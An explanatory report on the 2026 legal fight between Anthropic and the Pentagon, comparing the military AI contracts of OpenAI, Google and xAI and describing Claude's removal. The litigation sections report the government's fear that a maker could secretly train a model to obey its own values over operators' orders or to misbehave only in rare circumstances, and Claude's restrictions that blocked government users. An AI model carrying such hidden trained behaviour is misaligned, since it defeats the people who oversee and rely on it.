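In California, both sides asked Lin for summary judgment, a final decision without a trial. By then, the government had changed its account of the danger. Michael had said in a March 17 declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A week later, Michael wrote only about the risk from updates, and the government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's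 "true concern".

The government was now concerned about "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train a future version of Claude to follow the company's moral and political judgments instead of the Pentagon's orders. Fortune (2026) reported that at a hearing on July 30, Justice Department lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not properly evaluate them. The lawyers argued that the Pentagon therefore had to be able to trust the company that made them, and that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

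The government's best argument about the facts is that a model's maker could train it to misbehave only in rare circumstances, which testers might never create. A buyer who cannot fully inspect a product has to consider who made it. But this argument applies to every company that sells AI to the military, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models. The case against Anthropic therefore depended on the reasons for distrusting it in particular.

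### Lin's final ruling

On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on almost every claim, which a judge may do only if the important facts are not in real dispute. To decide whether an agency acted reasonably, a judge looks mainly at the record the agency had at the time. Lin found the record in this case "slim". The government's entire rationale was in the four pages Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures.

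The government argued that Anthropic had merely refused a contract term, so the case did not involve speech. Lin replied that Amodei had also explained the refusal in public. The Supreme Court held in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern, and that speech about them deserves strong protection.

The government had a better argument on motive. It said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the sanctions came only when he turned down the contract. Lin rejected this for several reasons:

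- The Pentagon had long worked under both bans without treating them as a security risk.
- Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain concern until the dispute was in the news.
- Trump, Hegseth and Michael had all complained about the company's rhetoric or its use of the press.
- The government now said Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract said, so signing would not have removed the supposed risk.

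Some evidence on motive supports the government. Hegseth issued his ultimatum two days before Amodei published his refusal, and he asked Anthropic to sign, not to stay silent. The strongest evidence against the government is Michael's memorandum, in which he himself gave the publicity as a reason.

The government also argued that it was free to act as any customer would. Courts give agencies some room to act against employees and contractors for what they say, weighing the speaker's rights against the agency's need to do its work. Lin held that this test did not apply, because an ordinary customer cannot tell the whole government and thousands of private companies to shun a supplier. She added that the government would have lost even under that test, because the measures went far beyond what any risk of a poisoned model called for.

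Lin accepted that judges should defer to the government on national security, but she found no specific reason to fear sabotage. The government had kept seeking a deal with Anthropic after the designation and was discussing uses for the company's new Mythos model. When she asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

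On due process, Lin weighed what Anthropic had lost, the chance of a mistake and the government's need to act without warning. The company had lost its right to compete for federal work, and the government had officially labeled it a potential adversary. The government argued that Anthropic's revenue had grown since then, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company during that time.

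Lin thought a hearing would have mattered because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, was a misunderstanding the company could easily have corrected. But Anthropic did not see his memorandum until the government filed it in court. The government said Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterward, but Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before a hearing. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it could have delayed any update it suspected.

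Lin relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in Hesai Technology's challenge to its place on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". The appeals court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to reply before labeling it.

Lin read section 3252, the procurement law, as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government claimed special expertise in predicting supply-chain risk and asked her to defer to its predictions. She answered that many technology suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, and that only Anthropic's questions and public criticism set it apart. If a supplier became a risk whenever officials found it too difficult to trust, the limits in the law would mean nothing.

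Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth said that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his letters to Congress did not discuss any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government said that a reorganization had given Michael's office the job and that any errors were harmless. Lin disagreed because these steps were the law's main protection for suppliers.

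Finally, Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, but Michael didn't finish the case for it until the following Monday. The argument about Anthropic's access to Claude then changed during the lawsuit. Michael's email to Amodei about being "very close" to a deal also supported this conclusion, but Lin said she would have reached it without the email.

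The government did win on some points. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She also ruled for several agencies on some or all of the claims, because they had taken no part in the ban or had taken only temporary steps. One was the National Endowment for the Arts, which she had used as an example in March.

Lin canceled Hegseth's contractor ban and the designation under section 3252, and permanently barred the agencies that had broken the law from carrying out the measures. The government had asked her to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its mistakes. Courts sometimes allow this when only the procedure was wrong, as the D.C. Circuit did in Hesai's case. Lin refused because Hegseth had also gone beyond what the law allowed.

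### What Lin left to the Pentagon

Lin did not decide whether Claude was safe for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or who should make that decision. In March she had written that choosing an AI product was the Pentagon's prerogative. Under both her rulings, the Pentagon may stop using Claude, end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, insist on a contract that allows all lawful uses, and buy from a company that accepts one. Agencies can also ban a contractor through the ordinary procurement rules if they have proper grounds and give the contractor notice and a chance to respond.

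The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, thinks this is too little. Joel Thayer, one of its senior fellows, said a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Lin would answer that the Pentagon can choose another supplier. That answer is good before the Pentagon signs a contract, but weaker once Claude is part of the software that officers use every day, because replacing it takes months and the supplier's terms still apply in the meantime. That difficulty is a reason to negotiate better terms or leave sooner, but it does not explain why the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using Claude.

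### The September ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's petitions on September 25 by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Anthropic had argued, much as it had in California, that the exclusion was arbitrary, unauthorized by law and unconstitutional. The court had to decide whether Hegseth had stayed within the law and had enough evidence, and Katsas found "ample support" for Hegseth's conclusion.

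Katsas relied on three facts. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The Pentagon was also unsure whether the model would work when needed, because of a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred a use of Claude in an overseas operation.

Although none of this is sabotage in the ordinary sense, section 4713 also covers a person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design so as to deny its use, and Katsas concluded that the Pentagon's concern fell within the law. On this reading, a restriction can count even if the supplier announces it openly. The courts therefore ruled differently partly because the two laws are worded differently. Kevin Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges took key parts of their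 reading from a dictionary, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The two courts also interpreted the same events differently. Lin did not hold the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention against Anthropic. Michael had accepted that the company's terms allowed the overseas operation, which makes the third of Katsas's facts the weakest, though officials could still have worried about what the company might object to next time.

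The courts disagreed on the constitutional questions. Katsas held that Anthropic had received due process because the Pentagon promptly told it about the exclusion and the reasons, and then let it respond. Lin had held that Anthropic should have had the chance to respond before it was excluded. On free speech, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had focused instead on Amodei's public account of the dispute. She had also considered Trump's order and the contractor ban, which look much more like punishment than a decision about what the Pentagon will buy.

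Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is probably a mistake for "did not", because the majority thought Anthropic met the definition.

### The position in December 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Full courts seldom grant such requests, but on November 20, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the D.C. Circuit probably would. It cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

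Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to challenge Lin's August ruling. Appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit, in San Francisco, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about the Constitution, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to settle the matter. The table shows the status of each measure after the rulings.

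| Measure | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Lin barred the agencies that had unlawfully carried it out from enforcing it |
| Hegseth's contractor ban | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Canceled by Lin |
| Designation under section 3252 | The Pentagon's national security systems | Canceled by Lin |
| Designation under section 4713 | The Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' work on them | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit; in force |

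The last row matters most to the military because the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to exclude Claude. By the fall, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The request for a rehearing does not suspend the exclusion, because the judges refused a stay in April. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and military contractors may use it in work for other customers.

Contractors have to work out which of their activities count as Pentagon work. The government's assurance in March about Claude Code concerned section 3252 and may not apply to the designation that survived. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider giving up Anthropic's products altogether. Hegseth had no legal power to order companies to do that.

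## What terms did OpenAI, Google and xAI accept?

OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do. OpenAI also obtained a limit on surveillance that is probably stricter than the law. Google's contract includes a sentence against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but lawyers who have looked at it doubt that it binds the Pentagon. xAI's terms are not public.

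xAI signed first. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on February 23 that the company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. OpenAI announced its deal on February 27, hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Google signed two months later. Such explicit wording is unusual in defense contracts, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, and Anthropic's original agreement did not contain it.

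### The wording OpenAI published

OpenAI released part of its contract on February 28. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score people's behavior. The contract language is looser than the red lines. It lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", and most of its limits refer to rules the Pentagon already had.

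OpenAI's models may not independently direct weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human to decide on each target, so the clause does not rule out any weapon the directive allows.

The February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", consistent with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other existing authorities. An agency could have argued that records anyone can buy are not private, or that monitoring under its own internal rules is constrained. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that this wording left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs".

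After heavy criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael to rework the contract. On March 2, OpenAI published two additions that the parties had agreed on but not yet formally signed. Under the first, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Under the second, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the models without a new agreement, but neither published clause contains that promise.

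The March wording directly addresses Amodei's main example, surveillance using purchased data. No statute forbids that practice, so OpenAI probably obtained more here than the law provides. This is uncertain because the wording opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a Pentagon lawyer could read to mean that the clause bans only surveillance that is already illegal. But the sentence about purchased data would then have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make a clause pointless.

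A Pentagon official told Axios that the additions showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The additions do show that the department would accept explicit terms on purchased data from a supplier that had already agreed to allow all lawful purposes. *All Lawful Use* describes the opposite suspicion, that OpenAI's safeguards had to be weaker because Hegseth would hardly have given OpenAI what he had just refused Anthropic. That was a reasonable guess about the February text, but it is less convincing about the March text because by then the Pentagon had lost one supplier and had a reason to keep the next one happy.

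OpenAI also says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen its limits. This would be valuable because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. But the published wording gives a date only for the weapons directive, in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Either the unpublished part of the contract ties it to the current rules, or OpenAI is interpreting the published wording generously.

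### The safeguards OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI argues that it has protections beyond the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, and it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other controls around a model. These include classifiers, programs that check how people use the model. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside Pentagon staff, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

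If this works as described, OpenAI could notice misuse that Anthropic would miss unless somebody told it, because Anthropic cannot see users' prompts.

Outsiders cannot check the description. The Intercept obtained a version of the contract dated February 27, but the government had blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight". The same document provides for OpenAI engineers in places such as combatant commands. They might see abuses there, but their job is to help staff install and use the system, not to police its use. The published text lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes and lets OpenAI run its filters as it likes, but it doesn't settle what happens if the filters block something lawful.

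OpenAI says the cloud rule makes autonomous weapons impossible, because such a weapon would need the model on board. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher similarly says that today's large language models are too big and slow to put in a drone. But a model in a data center could choose targets and send them to a drone by radio. The cloud rule makes some autonomous weapons impractical, especially where an enemy jams communications, but it does not rule them all out.

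Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a contract version that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which raises questions about the safety stack. OpenAI said this was an early Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the wording, which the final contract left out. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a separate document signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The evidence shows that the Pentagon wanted this wording but does not establish that OpenAI agreed to it.

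### Google and xAI

Google's deal, which The Information first reported in late April, covers "any lawful government purpose". Its main limit, which The Next Web quoted, is that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The clause includes target selection under autonomous weapons, so as written it covers more than OpenAI's clause.

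Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said the words "should not" carry no legal weight, so a use they discourage would not breach the contract. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that another clause gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to step in between finding a target and firing at it. The phrase may also apply to the surveillance half of the sentence, in which case even mass surveillance would be acceptable with enough oversight.

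Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Bullock told Nolan that if a safeguard stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it. He thought OpenAI's contract did guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract and that other parts might weaken the guarantee.

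A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the "consensus" against both uses without human oversight, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google managers also reassured employees that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning that it can send requests to the model but never holds the model itself. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the deal, doubts that this is much of a safeguard. He guesses in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the servers sit inside a sealed government network with no connection back to Google. If so, Google could not look for abuse as the supplier of an ordinary API can.

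The only information about xAI's terms is a report that it accepted the standard. On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to Hegseth in July that Congress knew almost nothing about the agreements except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She asked for the full texts, whether all eight were identical, how xAI's February terms differed, and whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not.

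The table compares the terms, using OpenAI's March wording.

| | Anthropic's request | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, even with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance | No known limit |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | Not where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | No known limit |
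| Beyond existing law? | Yes, on both | Probably on surveillance; unclear on weapons | In its wording, but probably not in effect | Not as far as is known |
| Who interprets the limit? | Both parties, or a court if they disagree | Both parties, but the Pentagon writes the policy that the weapons clause relies on | The Pentagon; Google has no veto | Presumably the Pentagon |
| What happens on breach? | Anthropic could object, sue or stop supplying | OpenAI says it could end the contract | Probably nothing | Unknown |
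| Who controls the filters? | Anthropic trains the model but cannot monitor or block its use | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, which must adjust them on request | Unknown |

Nolan reported that, according to legal experts, Google's contract appeared to be the most permissive yet. The comparison with OpenAI's contract is sound, but outsiders can't compare Google's contract with xAI's.

### One case: profiles from purchased location data

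Suppose a Pentagon unit, with its lawyers' approval, buys six months of phone location data for an American city. It then asks a model to work out where each phone's owner lives, works and worships, and to guess the owner's politics.

Anthropic's terms would forbid this, whether or not it was legal. They would be less clear about smaller-scale surveillance, such as monitoring the phones at a single meeting, because Anthropic has not said how many people surveillance must cover to count as "mass".

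OpenAI's March wording probably forbids this, though the February wording would probably have allowed it, because the unit would be deliberately monitoring Americans with commercially acquired information. The unit could not easily claim that the records were anonymous, since the clause covers "identifiable" information and the purpose is to identify people. If the unit belonged to the NSA or the Defense Intelligence Agency, it should not have access to OpenAI's models at all.

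The answer would be less certain if the unit were looking for a foreign spy and the Americans' records happened to be in the same file. The unit could then say that it was not "intentionally" watching Americans. Warren asked Hegseth about this possibility, which she called "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". The city's foreign students, most of whom are not US persons, would have little protection in either case.

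Turner treats surveillance as collecting data and profiling as drawing conclusions from it, such as whether somebody dislikes the government. OpenAI's contract mentions "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" but not profiling, while Slotkin's Senate bill names profiling. The ban on the "use" of purchased data suggests that OpenAI's clause covers analysis too, but including the word "profiling" would have removed the doubt.

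Google's contract would let the unit go ahead. This is the kind of request for which Gemini "should not be used", but Google could not veto it, and if the model refused, the government could ask Google to change the filters. xAI's terms would also allow it, as far as outsiders know. The Pentagon's rules on Americans' data would still apply whichever model the unit used.

### "Safety theater"

In the staff memo that leaked on March 4, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", meaning measures that look reassuring but prevent little. He wrote this the day before OpenAI published any of the contract, though he had seen the wording the Pentagon was offering Anthropic.

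OpenAI said its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It argued that other companies had reduced their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, while OpenAI had a contract, technical controls and its own people on site. It said it had taken the deal partly to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

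Amodei was largely right about the February contract language, which mostly restated rules that the Pentagon could interpret or change. OpenAI had a point about enforcement, because Anthropic had advertised that Claude Gov refused less and had no technical means of holding the military to its two bans. A loose clause with good monitoring might prevent about as much misuse as a strict clause that nobody can monitor, but OpenAI has not shown outsiders how good its monitoring is.

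Amodei apologized for the memo in an interview with The Economist in early March (a copy online is dated April). By then OpenAI had published the added terms on purchased data, which closed the largest gap in the deal he had attacked.

### What AI workers asked for

Employees at OpenAI and Google had tried to keep their companies from accepting the Pentagon's terms. In late February, some of them signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. The newsletter post *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns* counts more than 60 signers at OpenAI, the only available figure for that company, and 300 at Google. The Decoder later reported that more than 900 Google employees had publicly called on the company to back Anthropic's red lines. The later count is probably higher because employees kept signing the letter.

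After OpenAI made its deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman told staff that the company should not have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that he would rather the company did not work on weapons or spying, and that he wished the deal had come about in different circumstances. The contract improved within three days, though pressure from customers may have contributed as much as pressure from staff.

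At Google, Turner organized a private petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 people signed the petition, which asked for protections for Americans in line with Anthropic's red lines. Turner later regretted leaving out non-Americans. In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The New York Times reported that the brief made some officials more wary of relying on Google, so the employees may have delayed the deal.

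Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It would have permitted missile defense but banned untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control. A seven-member board, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have advised on contracts. Management could have overruled it, but would have had to disclose this to the company's AI staff in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, referred Turner to two senior policy staff, who Turner says never gave him an assessment. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the plan, but thinks Google could then have walked away.

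In April about 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not know what the military did with its models on classified networks, so refusing was the only way to be sure it wasn't involved in serious harm. Their demand went well beyond the position of Anthropic, which had sought classified work. Turner signed even though he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong line to draw. A Google DeepMind researcher later told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures.

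Google signed the Pentagon contract on the day it received the letter. It never announced the deal to its staff, according to Turner, and an internal memo said that Google "proudly" works with the military. In 2018, thousands of employees protested Google's contract for Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System, and the company let it expire. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in 2025. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs have since weakened employees' bargaining power and that Google has closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organize.

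Google has not accepted all military work. On the day Google confirmed the deal, Bloomberg reported that the company had quietly left a Pentagon drone-swarm competition, according to The Next Web. Turner took this as a sign that Google's ethics reviews can still stop an obvious weapons project. But under a contract that allows all lawful purposes, the reviewers would not hear about individual uses.

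Some employees left. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security, resigned in June, saying management had "lost its moral compass", according to Collins's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). Dean left in August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the contract. In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, quit Google DeepMind over its military contracts, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) noted that the BBC spoke that month to several DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to.

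## Did the refusal change how the government uses AI?

The refusal changed whose AI models the Pentagon uses, but there is much less evidence that it changed what the Pentagon does with them. In October 2026 the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The removal took about seven months, and for most of that time the military was using Claude in a war with Iran. Meanwhile, other government agencies, including one inside the Pentagon, wanted more of Anthropic's technology.

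### Claude in the war with Iran

When Hegseth announced the designation on February 27, he gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Within a week, CBS News reported that the US military was using Claude in the war (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). This did not violate the ban, because Trump had also given the Pentagon six months to stop.

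Anthropic and the Pentagon were about to meet in court, but they agreed that Claude should stay in service for the time being. Anthropic's terms allow intelligence analysis, operational planning and targeting with human approval, and Amodei said he did not want troops to lose important tools in the middle of a war, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

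Former Pentagon officials and contractors later said that the military had used Claude until late September for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran. They considered it essential for processing large amounts of information. Most of them spoke anonymously, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish article that draws on the BBC's reporting. In May, The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that the public does not know how much Claude contributed to the choice of targets.

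### Why the removal took so long

Engineers had to take Claude out of each program separately, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could run on a classified network. One expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Users had to adjust too, because each model makes different kinds of mistakes. People who had worked with Claude for months had learned to spot some of its mistakes, but with a new model they might trust answers they ought to check.

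In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some contractors moved faster. Within days of the ban, an investor at J2 Ventures, which backs defense start-ups, told CNBC that ten of the firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by September 1, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews, which cited a memo Breaking Defense obtained.

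The Pentagon missed its own end-of-August deadline. On September 10, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the department had moved all its work on Maven "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On October 5, a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

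Michael's account of Maven conflicts with Genbeta's report that Claude was still in the system more than a month after the deadline. Michael was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to make the removal sound quick. The former officials and contractors had less reason to exaggerate, though some of them may have been describing work they no longer did. Both accounts say that some classified work still ran on Claude in September, but they differ on whether it included Maven.

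### The replacements

The Pentagon began testing rival models at the start of March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. It asked 25 "power users" which ones they preferred. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI as the suppliers under evaluation. User preference is a poor measure of how often a model misreads an intelligence report, because users may not notice the error.

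Michael said in September that the change had "been great". He said troops who used Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he gave no figures. The comparison may have been unfair to Claude, since the Pentagon was unlikely to install new versions of a model it was removing, while Anthropic's rivals were supplying their latest ones.

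Another official was less positive, telling Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official mainly complained about GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Those limits would have slowed down work with Claude as well.

The lasting change is that the Pentagon no longer depends on a single supplier for classified work. Michael called that dependence a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any one company's model might fall behind. The Pentagon would therefore probably have brought in other suppliers anyway, but Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that the dispute made its negotiations with them more urgent.

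Having several suppliers also makes it easier for the Pentagon to handle another refusal. Anthropic could hold out for months partly because officials had nothing to replace Claude with. If Google or OpenAI now objected to a particular use, the department could give the work to another company, within the limits of its contracts. During the dispute, OpenAI obtained a clause on surveillance using purchased data. Anthropic's stand may therefore have helped produce one new restriction, but it may also have made it harder for suppliers to negotiate others.

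### Mythos and the White House

Relations with the rest of the government began to improve in April. Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release widely and gave it only to selected organizations. An agency could use it to find and fix security holes in its own systems before an attacker got in, or to attack someone else's systems.

By April 16 the White House and Anthropic were discussing how federal agencies might use Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The next day Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. The government worried, among other things, that hackers could use a model like Mythos to break into the financial system. Both sides called the meeting productive.

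They had agreed to keep the Pentagon dispute out of it. An official told Axios that "every agency except [the Department of] War wants to" use Anthropic. Another official complained that the company was using Mythos to "find friendly ears in the government", but admitted that this was working. On April 21 Trump said that Anthropic was "shaping up" and that a deal with the Pentagon was possible, according to VPNCentral's *NSA reportedly uses Anthropic’s Mythos despite Pentagon blacklist*.

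Two sources told Axios that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the designation, and one said other parts of the department were using it too. About 40 organizations had access to Mythos, and Anthropic had named 12 of them. Reuters could not immediately verify Axios's report, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

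The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the NSA had still been allowed to use Anthropic's products after the original ban. Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. Current and former officials also described tests of whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks.

The NSA is one of the agencies best placed to carry out the surveillance Amodei fears, but he had never refused to supply it. Anthropic's terms restrict how its models are used, not who can use them, and they allow cyber operations and foreign intelligence. An NSA analyst could use Mythos to look for a way into a foreign ministry's network without crossing either red line. Supplying the agency was consistent with Amodei's statement to the Financial Times that AI must not be "used against our own people" only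 if the agency kept to the terms.

The NSA's use of Mythos is more awkward for the Pentagon, which was telling judges that Anthropic might tamper with its models while the Pentagon's own agency relied on one to find weaknesses in its networks. Officials could reply that a short, closely watched use is less dangerous than putting a model into weapons and command systems. But NSA staff would have been showing Mythos the flaws that a hostile supplier would most like to know about. It is unclear whether the October announcement covered the NSA, though taken literally it did, since the agency is part of the department.

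The improvement was uneven. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic models, which it later lifted. Export controls restrict what a company may supply abroad, so these did not settle the dispute over the two red lines, but they showed that the administration could hurt Anthropic without using a Pentagon contract. At the beginning of September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

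### The school in Minab

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the Iran war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed that strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

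Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei said Anthropic did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He added that a human makes the final decision and that such a use would not have crossed the company's lines.

He was right about the lines, because Anthropic bans fully autonomous weapons but not help with choosing targets. If an officer approved the strike, Anthropic's terms allowed it, however bad the information was. Claude might have summarized an old file correctly and passed on the file's mistake. It might equally have had nothing to do with this target, because Maven combines many kinds of software and data.

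But the case shows how little judgment a human decision may involve. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, and planners may have picked some targets weeks earlier, so officers did not necessarily have only 86 seconds for each decision, but the pace makes it harder to believe that somebody carefully checked every building. An officer who approves whatever the system suggests is still a human in the process, so this would not breach Anthropic's ban.

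Amodei's uncertainty matters more for the wider dispute. More than three months after one of the most notorious strikes of the war, he could not say whether the military had used his company's model in it.

### Can a supplier enforce its limits?

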